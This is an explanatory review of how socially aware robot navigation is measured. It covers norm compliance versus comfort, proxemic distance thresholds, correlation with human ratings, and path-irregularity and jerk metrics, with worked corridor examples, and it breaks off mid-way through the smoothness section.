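# Measuring how well embodied agents follow social norms without reducing it to one score

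## Social norms, social navigation and the kinds of measure

Social navigation is robot movement in spaces shared with people, where a robot's behaviour toward those people counts as well as whether it arrives. Delivery robots in hospitals and robot clerks in shops both have to do this. Engineers largely agree on how to measure arrival, but not on how to measure the way a robot treats people. In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) put the number of metrics in use at close to a hundred.

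A robot drives down the middle of a corridor a little over two metres wide while a person walks toward it from the other end. In one version, the robot slows while it is still four metres away, moves to its right and passes with room to spare. In another, it stays in the middle at full speed and swerves at the last moment, and the person flattens against the wall. In both versions, the robot reaches the far end without touching anyone.

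Gao and Huang (2022), in *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation*, describe a robot much like the second one and expect it to cause significant stress even without contact. Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026), in *RESONATE*, a benchmark of 320 runs with a real robot and real people, use the usual criterion for success, reaching the goal without a collision, which both robots in the corridor would meet. They therefore score behaviour toward people separately, including on failed runs, since a robot that never arrives has still affected the people it met.

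In a third version, the robot and the person step to the same side, correct themselves, and step to the same side again, as most people have done when meeting someone. This too can end in a success. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) calls it the "reciprocal dance" and traces it to robots that fail to predict what the person will do.

### Norm compliance, comfort and acceptability

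Whether the swerving robot broke a rule depends on what makes something a rule. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm through people's beliefs and preferences. A rule of behaviour is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to the kind of situation at hand, and prefer to follow it, but only as long as they hold two beliefs. The first is that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation), and the second is that enough others expect them to follow it, possibly backed by sanctions (a normative expectation).

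Bicchieri separates social norms from conventions. A convention such as driving on the right solves a coordination problem, in which people mainly want to do what everyone else does. Social norms apply where interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating, and following one often means giving something up. By this distinction, keeping to one side of the corridor is a convention, while giving way is closer to a social norm, because whoever gives way loses time. Roboticists tend to call both of them norms. In this wider sense, norm compliance is how closely behaviour fits what people in a setting expect of one another.

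The definition complicates measurement because Bicchieri rejects any account of norms based on behaviour alone. People brush their teeth every morning whatever they think others do, so a regular habit need not be a norm. A prohibition on staring at passers-by leaves nothing to observe as long as everyone obeys it. Researchers therefore need to know a norm before they can check a trajectory (the recorded positions and speeds of a robot or person over one run) against it, because they cannot infer the norm from the trajectory.

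Comfort, by contrast, is a person's felt absence of stress, annoyance or threat near the robot. Social acceptability is whether the people affected judge the behaviour to be all right. A robot that does well on one of these measures will often do well on the others, but any two can diverge, so measuring one is not enough to report all three.

A robot can follow a norm without making people more comfortable, as a corridor experiment by Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022) suggests in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*. A humanoid robot passed 32 walking people on their left or right, at distances from 50 to 130 cm. The researchers expected people to prefer being passed on the left, in line with Dutch traffic rules, but the side made no detectable difference. Distance had a large effect, with average comfort rising from 4.12 out of 7 at 50 cm to 6.65 at 110 cm.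 However, the participants walked along a taped line, so they didn't have to work out which way the robot would go. Neggers and colleagues suspect that a robot choosing the wrong side on a collision course would bother people more.

Gao and Huang give a similar hypothetical case, in which a robot glides smoothly into a full lift before letting anyone out. They treat this as breaking a norm without causing discomfort. Karwowski, Szynkiewicz and Niewiadomska-Szynkiewicz (2024), in *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, think that breaking the norm in this case could itself cause discomfort. That seems right for at least some passengers, so comfort and compliance are probably linked more closely than the taped-line result suggests.

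People can find a robot's behaviour acceptable even when it makes them uncomfortable. Suppose the corridor is in a hospital and the robot is rushing an emergency drug to a doctor. Francis and colleagues use this case to argue that politeness can matter less than the task. A nurse who has to jump aside is uncomfortable for a moment but may well think the robot was right to hurry. Comfort ratings also don't show where behaviour becomes acceptable. Neggers and colleagues found that comfort rises gradually with the distance at which a robot passes, with no distinct point where the pass becomes acceptable. They chose a rating of 6 as the threshold, which corresponds to about 80 cm between the centres of robot and person, and said the choice was arbitrary.

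Norm compliance and acceptability differ most clearly when a norm is unpopular. Bicchieri describes norms that most people dislike but nearly everyone follows, partly because each person wrongly assumes that the others follow them out of conviction. Someone who broke such a norm would be doing something that most onlookers privately found acceptable.

Senft, Satake and Kanda (2020), in *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?*, first watched 54 pairs of people pass each other in the narrow aisles of a mock shop. In 99 of the 108 individual crossings, the person stepped aside, kept moving, and turned their body just before the two drew level. The researchers then had a robot meet 23 people in an aisle 95 cm wide. The robot stepped aside every time but turned in only half of the conditions. People rated the turning robot as warmer and liked it better, although the robot was nearly round and turning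 freed almost no space. Some said that the robot moved mechanically or had no interest in humans when it stepped aside without turning.

So a robot can follow the obvious rule of giving way and still make a worse impression. Turning could be counted as part of the norm, which is roughly how Senft and colleagues see it, and liking a behaviour is not quite the same as finding it acceptable. Still, a designer who had programmed only the rule about stepping aside would have missed what people responded to. Acceptable conduct also doesn't have to copy people. Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, prefer the term "socially aware" because it does not imply that robots should navigate just as humans do.

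### Eight principles

Francis and colleagues wrote their guidelines after a 2022 symposium that brought together researchers with quite different ideas of what "social" means. They settled on eight principles:

- Safety: do not harm people, other robots or the surroundings.
- Comfort: do not create annoyance or stress.
- Legibility: behave so that others can understand the robot's goals.
- Politeness: be considerate, both in movement (not cutting people off) and in signals (saying "excuse me").
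- Social competency: comply with the norms for sharing space, including arbitrary ones such as which side to keep to.
- Understanding of other agents: predict what others will do and accommodate it.
- Proactivity: take the initiative to prevent or end a deadlock, for instance when both parties have dodged to the same side.
- Responsiveness to context: adjust the weight of the other seven to the culture, the place, the task and the people present.

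Motion is legible when it lets an observer infer the robot's intention quickly and confidently. Francis and colleagues take the idea from Anca Dragan and colleagues, who distinguish it from predictability. Predictable motion matches what an observer would expect of that robot, whereas legible motion may depart from the expected path to make the goal obvious. The robot that moves right at four metres, earlier than it needs to, is moving legibly. Legibility can change what other measurements mean. Karwowski and colleagues describe hallway experiments in which the size of the sideways gap had no significant effect on discomfort when the robot signalled its side early, so the same 60 cm gap might be too close in one run and fine in another.

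The principles overlap, as Francis and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest treating the first seven as objectives for the robot to optimise and the eighth as the setting of their weights. Mavrogiannis and colleagues write a simpler version of this as a formula. Each agent picks the path $\tau$ that minimises

$$c(\tau) + \lambda\, c^{s}(\tau, \tilde{\tau})$$

Here $c$ is the agent's own cost, such as travel time, $c^{s}$ is a social cost that depends on the predicted paths $\tilde{\tau}$ of everyone else, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the social cost relative to the agent's own. A hospital robot with an urgent delivery would have a small $\lambda$. Mavrogiannis and colleagues leave $c^{s}$ abstract because how to define a social cost is still a research question, and much of the dispute about metrics is about that definition.

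### Kinds of measure

Francis and colleagues classify metrics in three ways. By nature, a metric is either surveyed or computed. Surveyed metrics come from questionnaires, or from sensors that pick up a person's reaction. Computed metrics need no person to answer anything; they are either hand-crafted, meaning that somebody devised a formula, or learned, meaning that somebody trained a model on human ratings. By variable, a metric can be social, non-social or all-encompassing, the last being an attempt at the overall score a person would give. By time scope, it yields a value either at each step or once for the whole task. A three-letter code records variable, nature and scope in that order. For the corridor encounter:

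| Measure | Variable | Nature | Time scope | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot arrived | Non-social | Hand-crafted | Whole task | NHT |
| Smallest distance to the person | Social | Hand-crafted | Whole task | SHT |
| The person's facial reaction, moment by moment | Social | Sensor | Step | SSS |
| A question about the overall quality of the robot's navigation | All-encompassing | Questionnaire | Whole task | AQT |
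| A trained model's prediction of the overall rating | All-encompassing | Learned | Whole task | ALT |

The time scope of a measure matters because some moments count for more than others. Averaging the step values is the easy way to get a value for the whole task, but if the robot is close to a person for only two seconds of a thirty-second run, the average mostly reflects the other twenty-eight seconds.

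The S at the start of the code indicates what a metric is for, but not whether it captures anything that people experience. That is a question of construct validity, or whether a measure captures the concept it is named after. For example, Francis and colleagues class a robot's average speed and its distance from obstacles as social metrics, yet a program could calculate both when no people are present.

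Comfort and acceptability depend on people's reactions, so the natural way to measure them is to ask people. Francis and colleagues report that many researchers regard ratings from people who met the robot as the gold standard. But collecting these ratings poses practical problems. Neggers and colleagues needed 1,152 passes, 36 for each participant, to measure the effect of distance and side for one robot at one speed, and lost 72 of them to technical faults. Small studies give variable results that other laboratories may fail to reproduce. Frequent questions also disrupt the encounter being rated, and an untested controller (the program that chooses the robot's speed and direction from moment to moment) may not be safe to try on people at all.

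Researchers therefore use proxies, measures that stand in for what they want to know. A program can calculate the smallest distance between robot and person for thousands of simulated runs overnight, and two laboratories with the same trajectories will get the same answer. Francis and colleagues recommend a common set of such metrics for early testing and surveys once a robot is reliable enough, but they concede that hand-crafted formulas often fail to capture the property they are meant to measure.

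Human ratings are an imperfect reference standard because they depend on the rater's viewpoint. *Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) showed 24 people in virtual reality the same robot paths from three viewpoints. Participants found the robot more disturbing from the viewpoint of the nearest pedestrian, whom it passed at 0.95 m, than from that of the farthest pedestrian or from overhead. Developers commonly use the overhead view when they design and tune controllers. A proxy that agreed perfectly with overhead ratings could still underestimate how disturbing the robot is to a pedestrian close to it.

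### Reading a correlation

Francis and colleagues found no convincing way to show that one metric is better than another. They propose correlating computed metrics with human ratings of the same runs. Several groups have since done this, mostly using one or both of the same two correlation coefficients.

Each coefficient runs from −1 to +1. A positive value means that high values of one measure tend to go with high values of the other, and a negative value means that high goes with low. Pearson's coefficient, $r$, measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. For distances $x_i$ and ratings $y_i$ with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$,

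$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Spearman's coefficient, $\rho$, is Pearson's correlation calculated after replacing every value with its rank (smallest, second smallest and so on). It measures how closely the two orderings agree and ignores the size of the gaps between values.

The two can differ a lot. Here are five invented runs of the corridor encounter with ratings from two people. In the fifth run the robot pulls into a side passage and waits.

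| Run | Smallest distance | First person's rating | Second person's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.6 m | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.7 m | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.8 m | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.4 m | 7 | 7 |
| Pearson | | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Spearman | | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The first person always prefers more distance, so Spearman's coefficient is 1. Pearson's is lower because the ratings rise steeply at first and then hardly at all, so they don't follow a straight line. The second person prefers closer passes across the first four runs but gives the fifth, the most distant, the highest rating. That one point raises Pearson's coefficient to 0.80, higher than the first person's, even though Spearman's is zero. Anyone who looked only at Pearson's coefficient would conclude that distance is a better proxy for the second person's ratings than for the first's.

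The choice of coefficient depends on its use. Choosing the better of two controllers requires only the right order, whereas predicting the rating itself also requires the right spacing. Real comfort data have the same shape as the first person's. In the experiment by Neggers and colleagues, ratings rose with distance up to about 90 cm and then levelled off. *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) uses both Spearman's coefficient and Kendall's, another rank coefficient, which compares how many pairs of runs the two measures put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders.

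*Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) reports a Pearson correlation of −0.316 and a Spearman correlation of −0.422 between human scores and one metric of intrusion into people's social space. Both are negative, as expected, since more intrusion should go with lower scores. Squaring Pearson's coefficient shows that a straight line accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in scores.

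## Intrusion into personal space

Intrusion is a robot's entry into the space that a person wants kept free. A program can calculate how far apart a robot and a person were, but not where that space ends, so somebody has to supply a limit. Most roboticists borrow one from Edward T. Hall, the anthropologist who in 1963 coined the word proxemics for the study of how people use space. Hall divided a person's surroundings into four zones, with these limits in Gao and Huang's review:

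| Zone | Distance | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Under 0.45 m | Embracing, whispering |
| Personal | 0.45 to 1.2 m | Talking with friends |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.6 m | Dealing with acquaintances and strangers |
| Public | Over 3.6 m | Speaking to an audience |

According to *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2021), Hall based the zones on observations and interviews and expected their limits to vary widely between cultures and individuals. Gao and Huang add that most of Hall's subjects were healthy business professionals from the northeastern seaboard of the United States.

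The zones describe how people interact at each distance, and walking past somebody is hardly an interaction. Pedestrians aim to keep about 80 cm apart when they pass each other, according to research that Neggers and colleagues cite in their 2022 study of walking people. Karwowski and colleagues report averages of 0.57 to 0.76 m for people passing in a hallway. Strangers therefore normally pass well inside each other's personal zone. Roboticists often count entry into that zone as a violation, which holds robots to a stricter standard than pedestrians follow.

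### The metrics

Suppose a program records a run in equal time steps, and $d_t$ is the distance from the robot to the closest person at step $t$.

- Minimum distance is the smallest value of $d_t$ in the run.
- Average distance to the closest person is the mean of $d_t$ over all steps.
- Time in each zone is the share of steps in which $d_t$ falls within each of Hall's ranges.
- Space compliance depends on a single threshold, $\varepsilon$. It is the share of steps in which the robot was closer than $\varepsilon$ or, subtracted from one, the share in which it kept its distance.
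- Time to collision is the time left before robot and person would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. The smallest value in the run is the usual summary.

Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms*, write the share of time below a threshold as

$$M = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}[\,d_t < \varepsilon\,]$$

where $T$ is the length of the run and the bracketed term counts 1 for a step closer than $\varepsilon$ and 0 for any other. They suggest 1.2 m for general use, citing Hall, and allow other values for other places and cultures.

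For time to collision, treat the robot and the person as discs with radii $r_R$ and $r_H$. If $p$ is the position of one relative to the other and $v$ their relative velocity, the time to collision is the smallest $\tau \geq 0$ that satisfies

$$\lVert p + v\tau \rVert = r_R + r_H$$

If no such $\tau$ exists, the two are not on a collision course and the value is infinite. This is the only metric in the list that depends on speed and heading as well as distance. Wang and colleagues propose a related metric. They project a rectangle in front of the robot and each person, as wide as the body and longer at higher speeds, and measure the share of time in which the robot's rectangle overlaps a person's.

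Other researchers replace the hard threshold with a penalty that falls gradually with distance. Gao and Huang describe a "Collision Index", which in its circular form is a bell curve around each person with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.28 m. The index is $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $d$ is the distance to the closest person, so it is 0.36 at 0.4 m and about 0.02 at 0.8 m. This avoids a sudden jump at the limit, but somebody still has to choose $\sigma$, which determines how strongly each distance counts as an intrusion.

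### One pass through a corridor

A person walks down a corridor at 1 m/s and a robot comes the other way at 0.5 m/s. They keep to parallel lines 0.7 m apart. The recording starts when they are 6 m apart along the corridor and stops eight seconds later, when they are 6 m apart again. Seen from above, the person is a disc with a radius of 0.2 m and the robot a disc with a radius of 0.25 m, so the gap between their edges is always 0.45 m smaller than the distance between their centres.

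| Metric | Between centres | Between edges |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | 0.70 m | 0.25 m |
| Average distance to the closest person | 3.14 m | 2.69 m |
| Time in the intimate zone | 0% | 9% |
| Time in the personal zone | 16% | 15% |
| Time in the social zone | 43% | 42% |
| Time in the public zone | 41% | 34% |
| Time closer than 0.4 m | 0% | 8% |
| Time closer than 0.8 m | 6% | 17% |

When distance is measured between centres, the robot never intrudes at a threshold of 0.4 m but intrudes for half a second at 0.8 m. Both thresholds are defensible, since 0.4 m is close to the limit of Hall's intimate zone and 0.8 m is roughly what pedestrians allow one another. A benchmark that tolerated no intrusion would pass this run at 0.4 m and fail it at 0.8 m. When distance is measured between edges, the run fails at both thresholds.

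Papers measure distance from different points. Wang and colleagues use the distance between positions. Neggers and colleagues also measure between centres, and note that their 80 cm threshold leaves only about 36 cm between edges. Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt (2006), in *Evaluation of Passing Distance for Social Robots*, measure from the side of the robot to the person, and describe Hall's intimate zone as reaching 45 cm from the body. If a program applies that limit to centres, the robot in this example cannot enter the intimate zone without hitting the person, because the two touch when their centres are exactly 0.45 m apart.

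Published reports don't always include enough information to convert one kind of distance into the other, or even to recover the distances. In the data for their meta-analysis, *How much distance do humans keep towards robots?*, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) note that they had to get some of the information by email or estimate it from figures and text.

The length of the recording also affects these measures. If the recording started and stopped at 12 m instead of 6 m, the average distance would nearly double to 6.1 m and the share of time below any of these thresholds would halve, although the encounter would be the same. The minimum distance wouldn't change, but it describes only a single instant of the run.

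Time to collision is infinite throughout this pass, because the two discs would miss each other by 25 cm. Suppose instead that both start on the same line and the robot turns aside in time to pass at 0.7 m. If it turns when they are 4 m apart, the time to collision has fallen to (4 − 0.45)/1.5, or 2.4 seconds. If it waits until they are 2.5 m apart, the time to collision has fallen to 1.4 seconds. The minimum distance is the same in both cases, but the later turn is probably more alarming.

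Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had 32 people each meet a robot five times in a hallway 3.2 m wide. An operator secretly steered the robot, at 1.4 m/s for half the participants and 2.8 m/s for the rest. Comfort was somewhat more closely associated with a projected form of time to collision than with minimum distance, though neither association was strong. The researchers chose high speeds because they expected the ratings at lower speeds to be too noisy, so time to collision may have less of an advantage for slow indoor robots.

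### Is closer worse?

Anyone who uses these numbers to score social behaviour assumes that, of two runs, the one in which the robot came closer is worse. That conclusion needs at least four premises:

1. The person wants the robot to keep away.
2. The robot had room to keep farther away.
3. Coming closer served no purpose important enough to justify it.
4. Extra distance costs the person nothing.

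All four hold when a robot passes a stranger in a wide, quiet hall, which is probably why the assumption seems obvious, but they fail in other everyday situations.

A robot that hands someone a cup has to come within reach, and the person wants it to. Karwowski and colleagues describe a study in which seated people preferred the robot to stop about 0.5 m away, so that they didn't have to stretch or stand up. A program with a threshold of 0.8 m would count this as intrusion throughout the handover. A robot that stopped at 1.2 m would get a perfect score but be less useful. The right distance may also depend on the object, which Oechsner (2025) investigated because nobody seemed to have studied it systematically. Francis and colleagues make a similar point about the robot's role, since a delivery robot should arguably stay farther from people than a robot that guides them.

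In a narrow corridor, the robot may have no room to keep away. If the corridor is 1.5 m wide, the robot and person from the example can get no farther apart than 1.05 m between centres, even with both of them brushing the walls. With the 1.2 m threshold, every pass in that corridor counts as intrusion. The robot in Pacchierotti and colleagues' study sensibly moved as far to the right as the corridor allowed, to signal that it had seen the person. A metric could give credit for that by dividing the distance the robot kept by the largest distance available, but the program would need the positions of the walls.

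An urgent errand, such as the hospital robot's delivery of an emergency drug, can excuse coming close to people, but it doesn't make them more comfortable with it. Trajectories don't record the robot's purpose, so someone has to add it, either as a label on the run or as an input to a learned, context-aware metric.

The designer also has to decide how much discomfort the task justifies. In their 2021 paper, Neggers and colleagues drew contour maps of comfort around a standing person and suggested that designers choose a contour to suit the task. The contour for a rating of 3.80 out of 7 is small and nearly round, while the one for 5.55 is larger and bulges out behind the person. In effect, the size and shape of personal space on such a map depend on how much discomfort the designer accepts.

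The evidence against the last premise, that extra distance has no drawbacks, is weaker. Pacchierotti and colleagues had ten people each pass a robot six times in a corridor 2.5 m wide, with planned gaps of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 m. The widest gap had the highest average comfort rating, 4.25 out of 5, but some participants found the detour larger than necessary, and one said the robot "was paying too much attention to him". The five participants with technical backgrounds slightly preferred the 0.3 m gap. They tended to walk faster, and the robot, limited to 0.6 m/s, was slow to complete the wider manoeuvre.

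*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) cites the study by Pacchierotti and colleagues as showing that excessively wide detours appeared inefficient. A few comments about a 40 cm gap are weak support for that claim, and Pacchierotti and colleagues describe their results as indications that need confirming. Changing the gap also changed how much the robot turned. At the smaller gaps it often barely had to turn, and some people felt that it was ignoring them.

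Later experiments don't settle whether comfort falls when a robot passes too far away. In Jafari and colleagues' hallway experiment, comfort was highest when the robot passed 0.75 to 1.0 m to the side and lower beyond that, but the association with sideways distance was not statistically significant. In the 2022 corridor experiment by Neggers and colleagues, comfort levelled off at 90 cm and showed no clear fall up to 130 cm. The safer conclusion is that extra distance stops helping at around a metre, and a wider detour takes the robot longer without benefiting the person. A score based on average distance would keep improving beyond that point, so a robot could do very well on it by staying out of any room with people in it.

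### How much distance people accept

Even if all four premises hold, the threshold must be set at the right distance, and experimental results on that distance vary widely. Neggers and colleagues (2021) contrast two sets of results for robots that approached people. In one, about 40 percent of participants were comfortable with a robot inside Hall's intimate zone. In the other, older people stopped a small humanoid robot at 160 to 180 cm. The robots, participants and situations all differed, so these results can't show how much each contributed to the difference.

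*CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026) reports an experiment that varied a robot's posture and kept nearly everything else fixed. A humanoid robot 1.18 m tall walked toward 41 seated people, who clicked a mouse to stop it at the limit of what felt comfortable. They stopped it at an average of 62 to 66 cm, depending on the room, when its arms were down, and at about 98 cm when its arms were stretched 45 cm forward. Individual limits varied widely. To stop before 80 percent of people would have clicked, the robot would have had to halt at 88 cm with its arms down and 147 cm with them stretched out.

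Gao and colleagues' estimates also show that a distance metric can give the same score to two approaches that people don't tolerate equally. At 1.10 m, about 8 percent of people would already have stopped the robot if its arms were down, but 36 percent would have if its arms were extended.

These distances were measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair, and they were larger when the robot's arms were outstretched. Measuring between edges would reverse the result, because extending the arms by 45 cm increased the stopping distance by only 31 to 36 cm, which left the nearest part of the robot 9 to 14 cm closer to the person. Gao and colleagues say that their design cannot show whether people were judging the distance to the torso, the hands or the robot as a whole.

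Direction matters as well. In the 2021 experiments by Neggers and colleagues, a humanoid robot passed 20 standing people and a boxy industrial robot passed 21 others, in front, behind and on either side. Distance had a large effect, accounting for 43 percent of the variance in comfort with the humanoid and 27 percent with the industrial robot. But passes behind people were less comfortable than passes in front, especially with the humanoid (4.19 against 5.47 out of 7). The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings for each side:

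$$C(d) = 1 + a_0\left(1 - e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}\right)$$

$C$ is comfort at distance $d$, $a_0$ sets the level that comfort approaches at large distances, and $\sigma$ sets how gradually it gets there. For the humanoid passing in front of a person, $a_0$ is 6.15 and $\sigma$ is 41.5 cm, so the predicted comfort at 70 cm is 5.7. When it passes behind, $a_0$ is only 3.92, and predicted comfort never rises above 4.9. If that holds beyond 90 cm, the largest distance the researchers tested, then passing farther behind someone cannot make up for their not seeing the robot.

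In the same team's second experiment on walking people, with usable data from 21 participants, comfort also fell as the robot's speed rose, and people liked being overtaken less than being passed head-on (4.55 against 5.51). In their first experiment, people rated the same set of distances at 6.19 on average when the robot moved farther away with each trial, and at 5.64 when it moved closer, so the ratings evidently depended partly on the change from the previous trial.

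People also differ in how much space they need around a robot. Takayama and Pantofaru (2009), in *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, found that people with experience of pets or robots needed less, and that gender, personality and the direction the robot faced also affected the distance. *SensHRPS* (2025) adds the robot's size, facial expressivity and social role to these influences, and concludes that comfortable distances are hard to generalise.

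Culture also affects preferred distance, but most of the evidence concerns distances between people. On average, people in Argentina, Peru, Ukraine and Bulgaria prefer to keep less than 90 cm from a stranger, while people in Romania, Hungary and Saudi Arabia prefer more than 120 cm. If people treat robots like strangers, a 1.2 m threshold would be larger than the average preference in the first group of countries and too small in the second. There is less research with robots. Karwowski and colleagues mention a study of groups in three countries, in which the best distance for an approaching robot was 0.8 to 1.0 m from the centre of the group. Francis and colleagues report that researchers who have examined cultural norms in social robotics think the subject needs more work.

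Surroundings seem to affect how people feel more than how close they let a robot come. Gao and colleagues ran their experiment in two rooms, one half as wide as the other. In the narrower room, people were slightly less comfortable and their pupils were wider, which can be a sign of arousal or mental effort, but the stopping distance did not detectably change. In *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work*, Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues (2022) had a manufacturing robot approach 72 people in a corridor of varying size, with and without a distracting mental task. Neither the size of the space nor the task had a significant direct effect on the distance people wanted. But both made people feel more aroused and less in control, and people who felt that way kept the robot farther away. Participants also let the robot come closer as they got used to it.

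### Distance as exposure

A distance metric measures exposure, meaning how close the robot was to people and for how long. Exposure often leads to discomfort, but discomfort can also be higher when exposure is lower. Gao and colleagues' participants stopped the robot farther away when its arms were outstretched than when they were down, yet rated their comfort lower, at about 3 out of 7 compared with just over 4. When people control the distance themselves, a large distance can be a sign that they are uncomfortable.

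People also influence the distance in ordinary encounters. When the industrial robot started on a line 60 cm to the side of a walking person, the closest distance between them averaged about 72 cm, and Neggers and colleagues think people were edging away. A robot's minimum-distance score likewise improves when someone flattens against a wall to avoid it.

A short distance does not show that the robot broke a norm. On Bicchieri's account, there is a norm against passing someone at 0.7 m only if enough people expect one another to stay farther away, and people in hallways regularly pass each other at about that distance. A robot can also break a norm from three metres away, for example by jumping a queue.

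Exposure is still worth measuring. In the passing experiments of Neggers and colleagues, comfort fell steeply at short range, so a controller that repeatedly takes a robot within half a metre of strangers probably has a problem. Comparisons between two controllers are fairest when both use the same robot, task, speed and corridor. Researchers also need to report the threshold, the points between which they measured distance, and when recording began, because each of these changed the results for the single pass at 0.7 m.

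## Path irregularity and smoothness of the robot's motion

Unlike intrusion, path irregularity and smoothness can be calculated from the robot's trajectory alone, without knowing where people are. Roboticists still tend to treat them as social metrics. Singamaneni and colleagues group measures of needless heading changes under "naturalness", and Wang and colleagues do the same with jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. They assume that direct, smooth motion looks natural to people.

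### One name, several quantities

Guzzi, Giusti and colleagues (2013), in *Human-friendly Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments*, defined path irregularity as unnecessary turning per metre of path. They had programmed small wheeled robots with a rule from a model of pedestrians, and they used the measure to see how the paths changed as more robots shared the space. If $\theta_t$ is the robot's heading at step $t$, $L$ is the length of its path and $\Theta_{\min}$ is the turning that the most direct route requires, their measure is

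$$\frac{\sum_t |\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t| - \Theta_{\min}}{L}$$

in radians per metre. One radian is about 57 degrees.

Later papers kept the name but changed the quantity. Biswas, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *SocNavBench*, a simulator that replays the recorded movements of real pedestrians, cite Guzzi and colleagues but average the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of its goal. If $\varphi_t$ is the size of that angle at step $t$ and $N$ is the number of steps, their measure is

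$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \varphi_t$$

in radians. *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (2024) sums the same angles without dividing by $N$, so the result doubles if the program records twice as often. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, also start from the angle to the goal but express it per metre of path. Their unit is the same as Guzzi and colleagues', but the quantity is different, because a robot can point away from its goal for a long time without turning at all.

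*Metrics vs Surveys* uses cumulative heading change, $\sum_t |\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t|$, which is the robot's total turning, including turns the route required. Path efficiency is $D/L$, where $D$ is the straight-line distance from start to goal and $L$ is the length of the robot's path, so a direct run scores 1. Francis and colleagues list a variant that uses the length of the shortest possible path for $D$ and gives zero to any run that fails. They include it to check that social robots don't get worse at ordinary navigation.

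### Four routes to a goal

Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s toward a goal 10 m straight ahead, passing through a point 5 m along and 1 m to the side. On the first half of the route, the angle between its heading and the goal grows from 0.20 to 0.39 rad. At the midpoint it turns by 0.39 rad and heads straight for the goal, so the angle is zero from then on. The average angle over the whole route is 0.14 rad, and the path is only 2 percent longer than a straight line.

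The table compares this detour with three other routes. In the second, the robot wobbles, swinging 15 cm off the straight line and back five times. In the third, it starts facing down an L-shaped corridor and follows it for 10 m along each arm to a goal at the far end. In the fourth, it drives 10 m straight at a person, who jumps out of the way.

| Measure | Detour | Wobble | Corridor corner | Straight at a person |
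|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average angle to goal | 0.14 rad | 0.14 rad | 0.57 rad | 0 |
| Summed angle, ten steps per second | 14 rad | 14 rad | 113 rad | 0 |
| Needless turning per metre | 0.06 rad/m | 0.28 rad/m | 0 | 0 |
| Cumulative heading change | 0.59 rad | 2.85 rad | 1.57 rad | 0 |
| Path efficiency ($D/L$) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1 |

The detour and the wobble have the same average angle, although the wobbling robot turns nearly five times as much. The average angle is four times as large for the corridor as for either of them, even though the robot in the corridor had no other way to go. Needless turning handles the corridor correctly, provided that the calculation of $\Theta_{\min}$ accounts for the walls. The robot that drives at a person gets a perfect score on every measure.

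The connection between angle and distance also provides a check on published figures. At a steady speed, the average cosine of $\varphi$ equals $D/L$, because only the component of motion toward the goal brings the robot closer. Biswas and colleagues tested four controllers whose paths were on average 4 to 17 percent longer than straight lines. For paths like these, the average angle can be at most 0.28 rad for the most direct controller and 0.55 rad for the least direct.

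Biswas and colleagues report averages of 1.56 to 1.68 rad. A right angle is 1.57 rad, and a robot that always headed at right angles to its goal would never get closer. Pauses facing the wrong way could raise the average, but not nearly enough to explain the figure for the most direct controller, which is the highest. The program probably calculated something other than the stated definition. Biswas and colleagues also infer from the lowest average that one controller takes relatively direct paths, but the lowest and highest averages differ by only 0.12 rad, and the standard deviations are about 1 rad.

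### Jerk

Heading measures ignore speed. A robot that drives straight toward its goal but stops and starts six times on the way still has an irregularity of zero. Jerk does register the stops. Wang and colleagues average its square over the run:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left\lVert \frac{d^3x}{dt^3} \right\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the robot's position and $T$ is the duration of the run. Biswas and colleagues use the average jerk without squaring it, in metres per second cubed.

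In *On the analysis of movement smoothness*, Balasubramanian, Melendez-Calderon and colleagues (2015) reject mean squared jerk as a measure of smoothness. They study how people regain control of their movements after a stroke, and argue that smoothness should not depend on a movement's size or duration, as jerk does. If a robot repeats a run at half the speed, hesitating at all the same places, its jerk falls to an eighth and its squared jerk to a sixty-fourth, so a slow robot can score well however much it hesitates.

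Multiplying by a power of the duration and dividing by the square of the peak speed removes this dependence. If $v$ is speed, the result is

$$\frac{T^3}{v_{\text{peak}}^2}\int_0^T \left(\frac{d^2v}{dt^2}\right)^2 dt$$

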